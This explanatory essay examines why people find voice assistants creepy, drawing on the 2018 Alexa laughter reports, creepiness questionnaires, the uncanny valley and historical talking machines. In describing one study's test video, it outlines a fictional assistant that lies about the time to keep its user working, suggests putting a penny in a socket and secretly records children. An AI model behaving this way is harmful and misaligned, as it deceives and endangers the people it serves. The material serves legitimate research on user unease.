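# Why some people find voice assistants creepy, and whether a body or a familiar voice helps

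## What is a voice assistant, and what does it mean to find one creepy?

A voice assistant is software that people talk to and that answers in speech. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT are well-known examples. The software runs on phones, in cars and on smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo, which are loudspeakers with microphones. People mostly use these devices for routine tasks, such as setting a timer or turning off a lamp. Occasionally a device does something that makes its owner uneasy, and owners tend to call this "creepy".

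In a typical case from February 2018, an Echo owner was in the kitchen when Alexa laughed unprompted. TechRadar's *Alexa scares some users with unsolicited laughter* reproduced the owner's Twitter post: "I thought a kid was laughing behind me." The laugh did no damage, but it unsettled two people.

Researchers disagree about why some people find voice assistants creepy. People may be disturbed by a voice without a body, by the sound of that particular voice, or by the thought that the microphones had been on all along. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. A robot with a face might help if the problem is the missing body, and a voice the listener already knows might help if the problem is that the voice belongs to a stranger. To judge between the explanations, we need a fairly exact idea of what these devices do and what "creepy" means, because many of the studies cited on the subject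 measured trust, liking or usefulness rather than creepiness.

### From wake word to answer

A smart speaker's microphones are always on, and software on the device checks the incoming sound for a single wake word, usually "Alexa" on an Echo. Fortune (2018) wrote that the wake word "triggers the device to listen", whereas *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* (McClure, 2026) explained that Echo devices technically listen all the time but do not record all the time. Both descriptions are fair, because "listening" can mean either checking sound for the wake word or capturing a request in order to act on it. A person who reads that a speaker is "always listening" may well think of the second meaning.

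After the wake word, speech recognition turns the user's next words into text, and other software works out a response. Older assistants matched the text to a set of commands, while newer ones pass it to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to compose replies. Speech synthesis then turns the response into an artificial voice.

The user sees none of this, so a mistake early in the chain can make the assistant seem to act on a whim. Amazon said of the 2018 laughter that Alexa could in rare cases mistake other sounds for the phrase "Alexa, laugh" (NPR, 2018). The software was carrying out a command, but the people in the room knew only that nobody had given one. Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues (2023) note in *Creepy Assistant* that a graphical interface displays most of its options, while the user of a voice assistant has to ask for them. Because it is hard to tell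 what a speaker can do, it is also hard to tell whether it has just done something odd.

Until recently, nearly all voice assistants took turns with the user, waiting for silence before they answered. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's turn-based voice feature with GPT-Live, a set of full-duplex models, which take in sound while they produce it. The old feature had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone* (2026). *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live Voice That Talks Like a Person* (Torres, 2026) compares the older arrangement to a walkie-talkie and the new one to a phone call. GPT-Live can stop mid-sentence when the user interrupts, and it responds to tone of voice. It also acknowledges users while they are still speaking, according to *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI's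 *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a version for developers that passes deeper reasoning to other models.

Newer systems have also produced stranger accidents than the 2018 laugh, which was the correct response to a command that the software had wrongly recognised. In June 2026 a family asked Alexa+, Amazon's updated assistant, to count to 40 for two five-year-olds at bedtime. Breathing and guttural noises interrupted the count, though nobody had said anything to prompt them. The parent reproduced the fault at least ten times, according to Android Authority, and then unplugged every Alexa device in the house, according to TechRadar. Amazon later found the cause and announced a fix, Android Authority reported. By October users were describing an Alexa that repeated "la" for minutes on end (McNeal, 2026, *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and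 users are creeped out*).

Most of the experiments on unease with voice assistants used smart speakers or recorded voices of the older, turn-taking kind. In 2023, Phinnemore and colleagues still described current assistants as offering the functions of a remote control, such as turning on a light. The experiments' findings may not carry over to a system that murmurs agreement while its user talks, and it isn't obvious whether people would find such a system more or less creepy. Full-duplex speech removes the awkward pauses that made older assistants sound robotic, but it also lets the machine speak without waiting its turn.

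### Creepiness and its neighbours

*Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018) presents one of several questionnaires that measure creepiness. It defines creepiness as a potentially negative and uncomfortable emotional response that comes together with a perception of ambiguity. The definition requires both a queasy feeling and uncertainty about how to judge the situation or how to behave in it, so it excludes cases where a person feels queasy and knows exactly why.

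Fear, the nearest of these, has an object, such as a dog with its teeth bared, and makes a person want to run or fight. Langer and König put creepiness closer to anxiety, in which the threat is unclear and the body prepares for something that may not come. Disgust also involves a clear judgment. Someone who smells spoiled milk knows it is off and has no doubt about what to do.

Distrust is easily confused with creepiness, especially where technology companies are concerned. To distrust someone is to expect them to let you down or harm you, and people can expect that quite calmly. Plenty of people assume that a free app sells their data and feel little when they open it. People can also find a technology creepy without distrusting it. *Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on mobile apps that found no connection between creepiness and any bad outcome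 users expected, and other work in which people willingly kept using technologies they found creepy. A study that measures only trust in an assistant therefore doesn't show whether people find it creepy.

Eeriness is the hardest to distinguish from creepiness, and in everyday English the words are close to synonyms. In research, "eeriness" usually means the strangeness people report when rating humanlike robots and animated characters. Langer and König argue that the term is used more narrowly than creepiness, is more closely linked to fear and, above all, doesn't involve ambiguity about what is going on. They also point to early evidence that questionnaires can measure the two separately. Not all researchers make this distinction; Woźniak and colleagues found that work on avatars and robots treated "creepy" and "uncanny" as the same thing. Eeriness ratings are therefore useful but indirect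 evidence about creepiness.

### Uncertainty about a threat

The best-known explanation for why ambiguity feels so bad comes from the psychologists McAndrew and Koehnke (2016). In *On the nature of creepiness*, they propose that creepiness is anxiety about whether there is anything to fear, or about what kind of threat it might be. Their example is a mugger with a gun. He is terrifying, but most people would not call him creepy, because the danger and its nature are clear.

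The theory assumes that missing a threat is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Someone who hears a rustle in a dark alley loses little by mistaking a cat for an attacker, but mistaking an attacker for a cat could be fatal. Evolution should therefore have favoured people who err towards detecting an agent, a being with intentions, when the evidence is weak. Social life complicates the response, because running away from an odd stranger who has done nothing wrong is rude, while staying may be dangerous. The person stays put and feels worse. On this view, the unpleasant feeling is useful because it keeps people alert until they can find out more.

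To test the idea, McAndrew and Koehnke asked 1,341 volunteers to imagine that a trusted friend had just met somebody "creepy", and to rate on a five-point scale how likely that person was to show various traits. Watching the friend before approaching scored highest among the individual behaviours, at 4.55. Laughing at unpredictable times belonged to a cluster of odd looks and mannerisms that averaged 3.87. Asked about creepy people in general, the volunteers agreed strongly (4.33) that they were uncomfortable because they could not predict what such a person would do. They slightly disagreed that creepy people have bad intentions (2.74, where 3 was neutral), which supports the distinction between creepiness and distrust.

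The survey supports the theory less than it seems to. It recorded what people believe about creepy individuals. It did not make anyone uncertain and then check whether they felt creeped out, so it cannot show that uncertainty is the cause. One result is evidence against the theory. Under the theory, people who feel creeped out are not certain of harm, but volunteers who agreed that they could not predict a creepy person also tended to agree that they were sure the person meant them harm. Every question was also about human beings, and McAndrew and Koehnke left open whether the reaction is specific to social encounters or extends to things like haunted houses.

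Still, the account fits the kitchen example rather well. Someone who thinks the room is empty hears a laugh behind them. It could be a child, who is no threat, or a burglar, in which case they should run, and for a second or two they cannot tell which. Seeing the Echo rules out a burglar but leaves them wondering what set it off, whether it had been recording, and whether it will laugh again at three in the morning. These questions are not frightening in the way a burglar is, but they are hard to settle.

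Amazon changed the trigger phrase to "Alexa, can you laugh?", which the software is less likely to detect by mistake, and made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. Even when the software mishears, people in the room now know what the noise is, and if McAndrew and Koehnke are right, that alone should remove much of the creepiness. Their theory also implies that a user who became certain a speaker was recording everything should stop finding it creepy and find it alarming or infuriating instead.

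### The uncanny valley

The other famous idea in this area is older and concerns how human a thing seems. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published a short essay on what he called *bukimi no tani*. According to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), the English name "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt.

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori (2012, authorised English translation) describes a graph of how much affinity people feel for something against how closely it resembles a human being. An industrial robot sits near the origin because it looks nothing like a person and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is partway up the first rise. Mori proposed that the curve plunges just short of full human likeness, and he put a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of this valley. The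 hand looks real at first, but when someone shakes it and feels a cold, boneless grip, their affinity turns negative. Beyond the valley, the curve climbs to its highest point, a healthy human being.

Movement makes the slopes steeper. An industrial arm gains some appeal when its gripper moves like a hand, while a prosthetic hand becomes more disturbing when it starts to flex its fingers. Mori described a robot with 29 pairs of artificial facial muscles whose smile turned creepy at half speed. He advised designers to stop at the first hill and build machines that are likeable and plainly artificial.

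Mori drew the curve from examples like these and measured nothing. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson complains in *No Place for Robots* that later writers have nonetheless treated the hypothesis almost as a natural law. It is also hard to apply to voice assistants, because Mori's essay discusses how robots look and move but not their voices. An Echo looks like a tin but sounds like a person, so it has no clear position on Mori's horizontal axis. Using the uncanny valley to explain why Alexa is creepy therefore extends the hypothesis to a case it was not built for. That extension may be right, but it needs its own evidence.

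### Treating a machine as somebody

Both theories assume that a person can react to a machine roughly as they would to a living thing. The classic evidence for this comes from *The Media Equation* (1996), by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford. In one experiment, people worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer's performance. Those who did the rating on the same computer gave higher ratings than those who used a different computer or paper, as if to spare its feelings. They also denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that people apply social rules to machines automatically, without believing that the machines are people. Voice assistants provide plenty of cues for this behavior, since many have a name, a gender and something like a personality.

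Four terms describe what can happen next, and studies often measure one of them while discussing another.

- Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as personality or intention, to something that is not human. One Echo owner in 2018 reported that the lights kept coming back on after repeated requests to turn them off, and that Alexa then "did an evil laugh". The word "evil" is anthropomorphism.
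- Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being and not merely using a device. Someone who eats dinner alone and feels that the assistant is keeping them company is experiencing it, whatever they believe about software.
- Mind perception is the judgement that something can act and plan (agency) or can feel (experience). An owner who suspects Alexa of switching the lights on deliberately has granted it agency, and one who apologises for shouting at it has granted it experience.
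- Embodiment means having a body that the user can perceive. The body may be physical, like a robot that turns its head towards the speaker, or it may be a figure on a screen.

An ordinary smart speaker is a solid object, but it lacks embodiment in this sense because nothing visible about it, such as a moving mouth or a turning face, accounts for its voice. We can call this lack "formlessness."

### The suspects

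The laugh in the kitchen was formless, artificial, in a stranger's voice, unrequested, and it came from a device with live microphones. An anecdote like that cannot show which of these features did the work. The candidate causes are:

- the missing body, which leaves a voice with no visible source. If this is what matters, a companion robot (a physical robot that people buy or study as company) should be less creepy than a speaker;
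- the sound of the voice, which may be too mechanical or, on an uncanny-valley view, not quite human enough for how human it is;
- the person the voice belongs to. A familiar voice might be the listener's own, a friend's, a public figure's or a dead relative's, and a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, can now supply any of them;
- the suspicion that the device, or the company behind it, is listening;
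- behaviour that nobody asked for, such as laughing, breathing or speaking up in an empty room.

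## What do people say makes a voice assistant creepy?

One way to choose between these causes is to ask people what bothers them. Researchers have used questionnaires, interviews and collages, and owners have volunteered many answers online. Most concern what the assistant does, what it knows and whose interests it serves. Few concern its voice or lack of a body, partly because of how researchers asked their questions.

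### The laughter of 2018

People were posting about Echo speakers laughing by 14 February 2018, three weeks before Amazon confirmed the fault. Atalaia and Gunderson (2025), in *Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, trace the story to a seven-second clip that an owner posted a week later. In the clip, a voice in a dark kitchen calls out "Alexa replay", a ring of blue light appears and fades, and the Echo laughs.

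*Amazon's Echo Speakers Are Spontaneously Laughing* (Vanian, 2018) reproduced posts from other owners. One, who was in bed and almost asleep when an Echo Dot laughed loudly, joked that there was a good chance of being murdered that night. Another had unplugged every Echo in the house. Five of these owners wrote about the laugh itself, when it happened or the fact that nobody had asked for it, and none of the five mentioned recordings or data.

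According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018), Amazon had sent a fix to the speakers by late on 7 March, the day it confirmed the problem. Amazon said the speakers had misheard a command, which would explain why some owners heard the laugh after an unrelated command. But others heard it when nobody had spoken, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) noted that Amazon had not explained those cases. One owner, whose post appears in Language Log's *Alexa laughs*, said the speaker had not chimed, as it would have if someone had woken it by accident.

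In one report Vanian collected, a Reddit user said that an Echo Dot in the bathroom had twice played what sounded like a recording of a woman laughing, both times at about ten at night. The user first suspected that the television was sending sound to the speaker. The app showed no sign of a command. The household then had the speaker laugh several times for comparison, and its laugh was different from the one in the bathroom.

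Late-night recollections like these show an owner working through the kind of uncertainty that McAndrew and Koehnke describe. Each check ruled out an innocent explanation and left the owner more puzzled. The recollections don't refute Amazon's account, though, since a smart speaker can mishear a television as easily as a person.

### Seven statements about an assistant

Phinnemore and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that designers could use to find out how creepy a new assistant was before releasing it. They searched for papers that mentioned both "creepy" and "voice assistant" and found 343. After removing those that used "creep" as a verb or to describe stalking on social media, they had 167. They took 381 quotations from these papers, sorted them by the cause of creepiness each one suggested, and wrote 51 statements for people to agree or disagree with. After comments from four specialists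 in voice assistants, creepy technology and interface design, the team cut two statements and added 39, bringing the total to 88.

To find out which of the 88 were worth keeping, the team recruited 198 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half had given a command to a voice assistant before. Each person read one of three stories about a fictional assistant called Emery. In one, Emery works out that its owner is about to leave the flat and unlocks the door without asking. Later it coaches the owner about a job offer and signs off with a saying that only the owner's parent uses. In another, Emery interrupts a dinner party to ask two guests about their trip to Vancouver, which it learned about by recording the children. The guests had told nobody about the trip because they were hoping to adopt a child there.

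Respondents then rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The team used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, to discard statements that were weak or belonged to several groups. The seven remaining statements, paraphrased, were that the user has little control over the assistant, and that the assistant acts against the user's interests, is deceptive, could harm people by accident, collects too much data, ignores social norms, and offers too little benefit to be worth using.

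The score is the sum of the seven ratings, so it runs from 7 to 49. An imaginary Echo owner who has just heard the laugh at night might give 6 to the lack of control, 6 to data collection and 6 to breaking social norms, since people don't normally laugh at nothing. She might give 3 each to acting against her interests, deception and accidental harm, and 2 to the complaint about benefit, because she still likes the timers. Her total is 29, one point more than someone who was neutral about everything. She could be very creeped out and still score this close to neutral, because none of the seven statements mentions feeling uneasy.

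To see whether the scale could tell a creepy assistant from an ordinary one, Phinnemore and colleagues made two videos. In the creepy one, the assistant gives its user the wrong time so that he or she will keep working. It recommends a book about connecting it to more devices, and it suggests putting a penny in an electrical socket as a fun challenge. When it plays the wrong music and corrects itself, it whispers "is that okay". Asked to put chicken on a shopping list, it adds cookies. The ordinary assistant plays the right music, recommends a bestseller and finds a coupon for carrots. (It brings up the penny too, but advises against it.)

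A hundred people each watched one of the videos. Among those who had used an assistant before, the creepy one scored an average of 34.28 and the ordinary one 21.92. Among those who had not, the averages were 36.00 and 26.00. The creepy assistant scored higher in both groups. The groups differed mainly on the ordinary assistant, which non-users scored about four points higher than users did.

The scale nevertheless failed this first validation. If its seven statements all measure one thing, people's answers should fit a simple pattern. The team measured that fit with an index whose usual minimum is 0.9, and with everybody included, it came to 0.88. No single statement was weak enough to explain the low result, so the team left out the 50 non-users, and the index rose to 0.94. A new sample of 100 people, all of whom had used an assistant, produced 0.97. The scale is therefore valid only for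 people who have given an assistant at least one command.

Phinnemore and colleagues suspect that the non-users worsened the fit because they find all voice assistants creepy, even harmless ones. But the non-users' average of 26.00 is still slightly below neutral, and a group can give higher ratings on every statement without changing how the statements relate to each other. The statements may relate differently for people who have never used an assistant and have to guess how much control or benefit it would offer. This is also a guess, because the team did not report the fit for non-users alone. The gap between the groups also does not show that using an assistant makes it less creepy, since people who dislike the idea may never try one.

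The second sample's answers to the individual statements are more informative than the totals:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Creepy video | Ordinary video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has little control | 4.74 | 2.88 | 1.86 |
| It acts against the user's interests | 5.28 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| It is deceptive | 5.40 | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| It could harm people by accident | 5.40 | 3.56 | 1.84 |
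| It collects too much data | 5.62 | 3.84 | 1.78 |
| It ignores social norms | 5.14 | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| It offers too little benefit | 5.12 | 3.12 | 2.00 |
| Total | 36.70 | 22.10 | 14.60 |

Viewers rated both assistants highest on data collection, but this was also where the two assistants' ratings differed least. Viewers were close to neutral on whether the ordinary assistant collected too much data, even though they had just heard it promise to erase everything after two minutes. The ratings for deception and bad manners differed more. Perhaps people suspect any assistant of gathering data, and start to find one creepy when it also misbehaves.

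The scripts limit how much anyone can conclude from this. The team wrote and numbered lines of the creepy script to match particular statements, so a video about a deceptive assistant was almost bound to score high on deception. The ratings show that viewers noticed the deception, but not that deception makes an assistant creepy.

It is also somewhat unclear what the total measures. In both experiments, people filled in an older creepiness scale and a usability questionnaire. In the second, the new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the older creepiness scale and −0.78 with usability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The first experiment gave a similar result. High scores were therefore linked to low usability ratings at least as strongly as to high scores on the older creepiness scale.

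### Why the scale is silent about voices and bodies

None of the seven statements concerns how an assistant looks or sounds, but this omission is not evidence that they don't matter. Phinnemore and colleagues deliberately left vocal qualities such as pitch and tone to later work. Other researchers had already studied these at length, and many assistants offer a choice of voices.

A few of the candidate statements described the assistant as sounding too human, not human enough or threatening, or as looking threatening or too cute. None of them remained after the experts' review and the factor analysis. But the 198 people whose answers decided which statements stayed had only read about Emery. One story gave it a sing-song voice and another a monotone, but nobody heard either, so these readers had little basis for judging whether Emery sounded too human.

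The assistant's voice changed between the videos along with everything else. The creepy assistant whispered because earlier researchers had found whispering creepy, but there was no third video in which a well-behaved assistant whispered. Any unease the whisper caused could affect the total score only indirectly, for instance through the statement about social norms. We can't tell from these scores whether a different voice or a face would have helped.

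### What two earlier scales count as creepy

The choice of statements matters because researchers' creepiness questionnaires measure rather different things. Langer and König ask people to rate a situation using ten statements. Half describe a bad feeling, such as queasiness or an indefinable fear, and the other half describe confusion about what is going on or how to behave.

They developed the scale with a video that has no voice assistant. A computer freezes, and its owner starts texting a friend for help. Before the owner can send the text, a stranger calls from "Computer Solutions", describes the fault exactly and offers to fix it. Viewers explained the events in very different ways. Some saw a hacker or a scam, some saw surveillance, and a few Americans mostly saw a user who was bad with computers. American viewers averaged 4.51 out of 7 for the bad feeling and 4.38 for the confusion,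 and Germans scored slightly higher on both.

In Langer and König's further sample of 153 Germans, people who found the call creepier tended to have more privacy concerns (a correlation of 0.36) and to find the situation less controllable (−0.39) and less transparent (−0.27). The lack of transparency was linked to confusion but had no clear link to the bad feeling. Langer and König dropped two statements that one would expect to be central, that the situation was unpredictable and that the viewer was not in control of it, because neither fitted with the rest in the first sample. On their scale, a lack of control tends to accompany creepiness, whereas Phinnemore's team made it part of what creepiness means.

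Woźniak and colleagues ask people to rate an object at first sight using eight statements about whether its design suggests bad intentions, whether it is unsuitable for everyday life and whether it is unpredictable. The statements about unsuitability concern looking bizarre and being laughed at in public. That focus makes sense because the team ran ten focus groups, mostly about a device that reads muscle activity through electrodes on the skin, and then surveyed 209 people about prototypes that included a remote-controlled bottom wiper. To validate the scale, the team showed people a video of somebody logging in to a computer. Logging in with brain waves averaged 35.12 on a range from 9 to 63, compared with 22.24 for typing a password.

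This scale suits smart speakers badly. Phinnemore's second sample had to rate whether they would feel uneasy wearing the system in public. For the creepy assistant, that statement had the highest average of the eight, 4.66, though it is unclear what people took wearing a smart speaker to mean. Still, this is the only one of the three scales with a statement about appearance, and none of them has one about sound.

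In the one focus group remark about voice assistants, a participant recalled finding Alexa "super creepy" when it came on the market, and sometimes thought someone was listening in.

### People who decided against buying one

Raff, Rose and Huynh (2024), in *Perceived creepiness in response to smart home assistants*, studied people who do not own an assistant. They began with ten who had considered getting one to run their homes and decided against it. Each made a collage from pictures found online and explained every picture in an interview. The researchers sorted the reasons for refusing into four groups: creepiness, privacy concerns, loss of control and the immaturity of the technology. Creepiness made up the largest share of the remarks.

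This is weak evidence that creepiness is more than worry about privacy and control. The participants' explanations seemed to need a separate heading, but there were only ten participants, and the researchers who sorted the explanations had set out to explore creepiness.

For their next study, Raff and colleagues wrote their own creepiness scale, which has almost nothing in common with the one from Phinnemore's team. All seven statements describe a feeling, for example that the assistant "creeps me out" or makes the person uneasy, and none mentions data, control or deception. Because the scale leaves out the supposed causes of creepiness, researchers can use it to test whether those causes produce the feeling without assuming in the questions that they do.

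To choose the statements, the team had 313 non-owners read about a fictional assistant called QUANTUM and also measured several related attitudes. Creepiness shared 64% of its variation with fear, 49% with the sense that QUANTUM invaded people's privacy, and only 17% with uncertainty about the technology. McAndrew and Koehnke's theory that creepiness is mainly about ambiguity would have predicted something closer to the reverse. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because a scale made up entirely of bad feelings will naturally resemble fear, and the fear measure had just two statements. Still, the results suggest that when people call an assistant creepy, they often mean, more or less, that it scares them.

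The main experiment had 553 participants, again all non-owners. Each read about a man called Bobby who buys QUANTUM and asks it where to go on holiday. It recommends Tenerife. Raff and colleagues varied whether an app explained how QUANTUM had chosen Tenerife or the method was a trade secret. They also varied whether QUANTUM was a speaker that Bobby could put anywhere in a room or was hidden in the walls and ceiling.

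Secrecy raised creepiness by 0.55 of a point on a seven-point scale, and building the hardware into the walls raised it by 0.51, both small effects by the usual standards. However, the team's reported averages cannot all be right. Participants averaged 5.44 and 4.89 when divided by secrecy, but the same participants averaged 4.28 and 3.75 when divided by hardware. The overall average should be the same either way, but it differs by about a point. The differences between conditions match the team's regression results and are probably sound, but the averages are not reliable measures of how creepy people found QUANTUM.

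The effect of the hardware is little evidence about robots, because neither a speaker on a shelf nor a system built into the room has a body. The effect may have nothing to do with form. People can unplug a speaker or carry it out of the bedroom, but they can't do either with a ceiling. People who read about microphones in the walls may also imagine them in every room. Surveillance and loss of control would then explain this result as well.

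Raff and colleagues also found that each extra point of creepiness went with 0.57 of a point more resistance to the device. People who resisted it were less willing to use it, mostly because they also thought it less useful. Through this chain, the explaining app raised the intention to use QUANTUM by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is small, and the later links are only correlations, since the experiment varied the secrecy and the hardware but not creepiness itself. People who have no use for a talking speaker may call it creepy because that seems a better reason to reject it.

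Finally, the team brought together six non-users who already found such assistants creepy, to watch a video of one and discuss what they would do about it. Some would allow it only in the kitchen, to set a timer. Some would avoid certain subjects when it was in the room, or check a room for devices first. Nearly everything they wanted from manufacturers would help them know what the assistant was doing or make it stop, such as a light that shows when it is listening, a physical button, a log that explains each recommendation and an outside body to inspect the software. One participant instead wanted a more human assistant that would feel like a friendly companion. Another said people can be creepy in the same way, when someone suddenly speaks and you hadn't known they were in the room.

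### Alexa as a monster

People have written a good deal of fiction about Alexa, and it can include causes of unease that researchers left out of their questionnaires. Atalaia and Gunderson studied six horror stories from NoSleep, a Reddit forum where writers and readers pretend the stories are true, and three of Amazon's Super Bowl advertisements. They found three overlapping sources of dread: surveillance by a powerful company, a machine that acts erratically, and an intruder in the most private parts of the home.

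The story "The Truth About Alexa" appeared on 8 March 2018, the day after Amazon explained the laughter. Its narrator, supposedly an Amazon employee, reveals that Alexa gathers data on humanity for extraterrestrials. "My Amazon Alexa Does More Than Just Laugh" followed six days later. In it, Alexa orders knives, bleach and a large tarpaulin for a stranger named Peter, who turns out to be a former tenant who murdered his girlfriend. In "Knock Knock", an Alexa that keeps repeating half a joke startles its owner into shooting her boyfriend. Several of the narrators let the device into their homes because they trust it, and that trust makes them vulnerable.

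Amazon's advertisements joke about the same fears that comedy does. One from 2019 showed imaginary failed products, including an Alexa dog collar that let the dog order its own treats. One from 2023 showed a couple whose Alexa could read their minds and said aloud what they thought of each other. Atalaia and Gunderson argue that the jokes defuse the fears by making them look silly. Whether or not this works, Amazon probably believed that some people had these fears, since it paid to joke about them during the Super Bowl.

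The stories can show which ideas writers use to make Alexa frightening, but none of this evidence shows how common the worry is. Atalaia and Gunderson picked the most popular NoSleep stories that featured Alexa and the advertisements that best displayed its disturbing side. Horror stories are also meant to frighten readers, so a forum for them won't include accounts from contented owners.

Stories about voice assistants readily draw on surveillance and loss of control, as the questionnaires would suggest. They also draw on the voice, which the questionnaires leave out. In "More Than Just Laugh", the first laugh is mechanical, but the one that alarms the narrator is deeper and sounds "as if it had breath in it". Another speaker murmurs like Darth Vader. In a story about a meditation app, a British woman replaces Alexa, introduces herself as Alexa's cousin and convinces the listener that sand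 is smothering her. Writers may rely on the voice because they have few other ways to make a plastic cylinder menacing, but the pattern is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the voice is irrelevant.

### How far do surveillance and loss of control go?

Privacy concerns can make a technology creepy even without an artificial voice or a missing body. The caller in Langer and König's video is a human on the telephone, and people are disturbed that he knows about the broken computer. Phinnemore and colleagues cite research on chatbots and phone apps in which privacy concerns made people find the software creepier. A voice assistant gives people the same reasons for unease and more, because it sits in the home with its microphones on.

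It is harder to say how much of the unease privacy concerns and a lack of control explain. Based on the correlations Langer and König published, the two together account for a little under a quarter of the differences in how creepy people found the call. In Raff and colleagues' study of QUANTUM, feeling that one's privacy was invaded accounted for about half on its own, but the researchers had designed that version of QUANTUM to be as secretive and as hard to see as possible. The unease may also come first and make people quicker to suspect a device of spying.

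Fear of surveillance also doesn't explain the timing well. The owners who posted in February 2018 had the same microphones in their homes in January, but then the speaker did something nobody had asked for. Amazon's remedy addressed that behavior and left the microphones unchanged. Ongoing suspicion about data may explain why some people never buy an assistant, or why others keep theirs in the kitchen, but loss of control seems a better explanation for why an owner unplugs one at a particular moment. The two concerns probably reinforce each other, since a speaker that laughs unprompted reminds people that it can hear them.

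NPR's *Alexa, Please Stop Laughing* (2018) quotes an owner whose lights kept coming back on. The owner had lost control of the lights, but no voice was involved, and the owner just repeated the request to turn them off. The word "evil" came in only when Alexa laughed. One post can't show that the voice made the difference, but it suggests a comparison that neither Phinnemore's team nor Raff's made. A study could give people the same fault three times, once with a laugh, once with a spoken sentence and once with a plain beep. If the beep unsettled them as much as the laugh did, the voice would not be the cause.

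## Does a voice unsettle people because it has no body?

When the Echo in the kitchen laughed, nothing on it moved. Perhaps that was the main reason the laugh was unsettling, since people expect a laugh to come from a mouth. The questionnaires described so far don't help much in testing this, because their statements barely cover what an assistant looks like.

Formlessness could unsettle people in at least three ways, which are easy to run together. They are worth separating because they suggest different remedies.

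### What a missing body might do

One argument is that people can't tell what a voice without a body is attending to. When a person talks to you, you can see where they are and, from their eyes, roughly what they are attending to. The owner of a smart speaker can tell where the sound comes from, but much of the software runs in a distant data centre, and the same assistant may also answer from the phone or the television. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, contrast assistants with robots and electronic toys. A toy robot seems self-contained because it uses its own sensors and reacts on the spot. An assistant seems to be in several places at once and to draw on sources beyond the device, such as the internet or sensors elsewhere in the house. If creepiness is uncertainty about a threat, as McAndrew and Koehnke propose, then people have good reason to find an assistant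 creepy when they don't know what it is attending to.

Festerling and Siraj reviewed research on how children understand these devices and did not measure unease. They also point out that a smart speaker is still a physical object and gives signals people can read, such as a pulsing ring of light. If attention is what matters, a clearer light might help as much as a face.

Another argument is that a voice assistant's human voice conflicts with its appearance. Carolus and Wienrich (2022), in *Imagine this smart speaker to have a body*, describe smart speakers as talking like people while looking like loudspeakers. They draw on an older claim by Clifford Nass and Li Gong that, until recently, anyone who heard speech could safely assume another person was present. On this view, people find it unpleasant to hear a person but see a loudspeaker, even if they aren't worried about microphones. A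 clearer indicator light wouldn't help, but a more human body or a less human voice might.

The last argument comes from the French composer and critic Michel Chion, who wrote about film characters the audience hears but does not see in *The Voice in Cinema* (1982). He argued that such a voice seems to be everywhere, to see and know everything, and to have unlimited power, and that it loses this power once the film shows the mouth it comes from. In *The Wizard of Oz*, nobody fears the terrible voice after a dog pulls back a curtain and reveals the flustered man speaking. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has no mouth to show, and its voice can reach the astronauts almost anywhere on the ship.

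The horror stories that Atalaia and Gunderson studied fit Chion's description closely. One narrator warns readers that Alexa "is everywhere." In another story, Alexa tells its owner that it can see and hear everything people do when they think they are alone, although an ordinary Echo has no camera. But Chion was interpreting films, and a director can write a voice's lines to make it seem all-powerful. He also distinguished such voices from that of a narrator with no stake in the story, which is just as bodiless but frightens nobody. People also don't always mind a voice that can reach them anywhere. Festerling and Siraj cite preliminary research suggesting that families particularly like having the assistant on several devices around the home.

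### Kempelen's talking box

People had to make sense of a talking box long before Alexa. In 1783 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Habsburg official, took two machines on a tour of Europe. One was a life-size figure of a Turk that appeared to play chess, with a human player hiding inside. The other was a genuine speaking machine, with bellows for lungs, a vibrating reed for vocal cords and a rubber funnel for a mouth, which Kempelen worked by hand. Kulcsár-Szabó (2025), in *Politics, Assistance, and Aesthetic Aspects in Kempelen's Speaking Machine*, notes that Kempelen made no attempt to give it a human shape. It was a wooden box with a cover that hid his hands as he worked it. According to Riskin (2024), in *"You Are My Friend"*, it said things like "come with me to Paris", indistinctly and in a childish voice.

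Accounts of the reaction differ a good deal. Atalaia and Gunderson write that some people gasped with wonder and asked to touch the machine, while others fainted or fled screaming. Some imagined it as a little girl who lacked only a body. The fainting may have been a reaction to the chess player, which Kempelen showed on the same tour. Engelsberg Ideas' *The true genius of automata* describes ladies fainting from fear in a passage that seems to be about that machine.

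Others found the voice charming. Karl Gottlieb von Windisch called it a gentle alto, quite pleasant apart from a rattling R, but he was a friend of Kempelen's. In *Machine Speak*, Williams quotes a very similar description in French that also compares the voice to a five-year-old child's.

Many educated people refused to believe that Kempelen's machine could speak. Fabian Brackhane's preface to the 2017 edition of Kempelen's *Mechanismus der menschlichen Sprache* reprints part of an anonymous 1784 review whose writer was sure that a hidden person was talking through a tube. The reviewer noticed that most of the machine's reported words used sounds made with the lips and throat, and concluded that Kempelen had not yet found the right position for the tube to produce other sounds.

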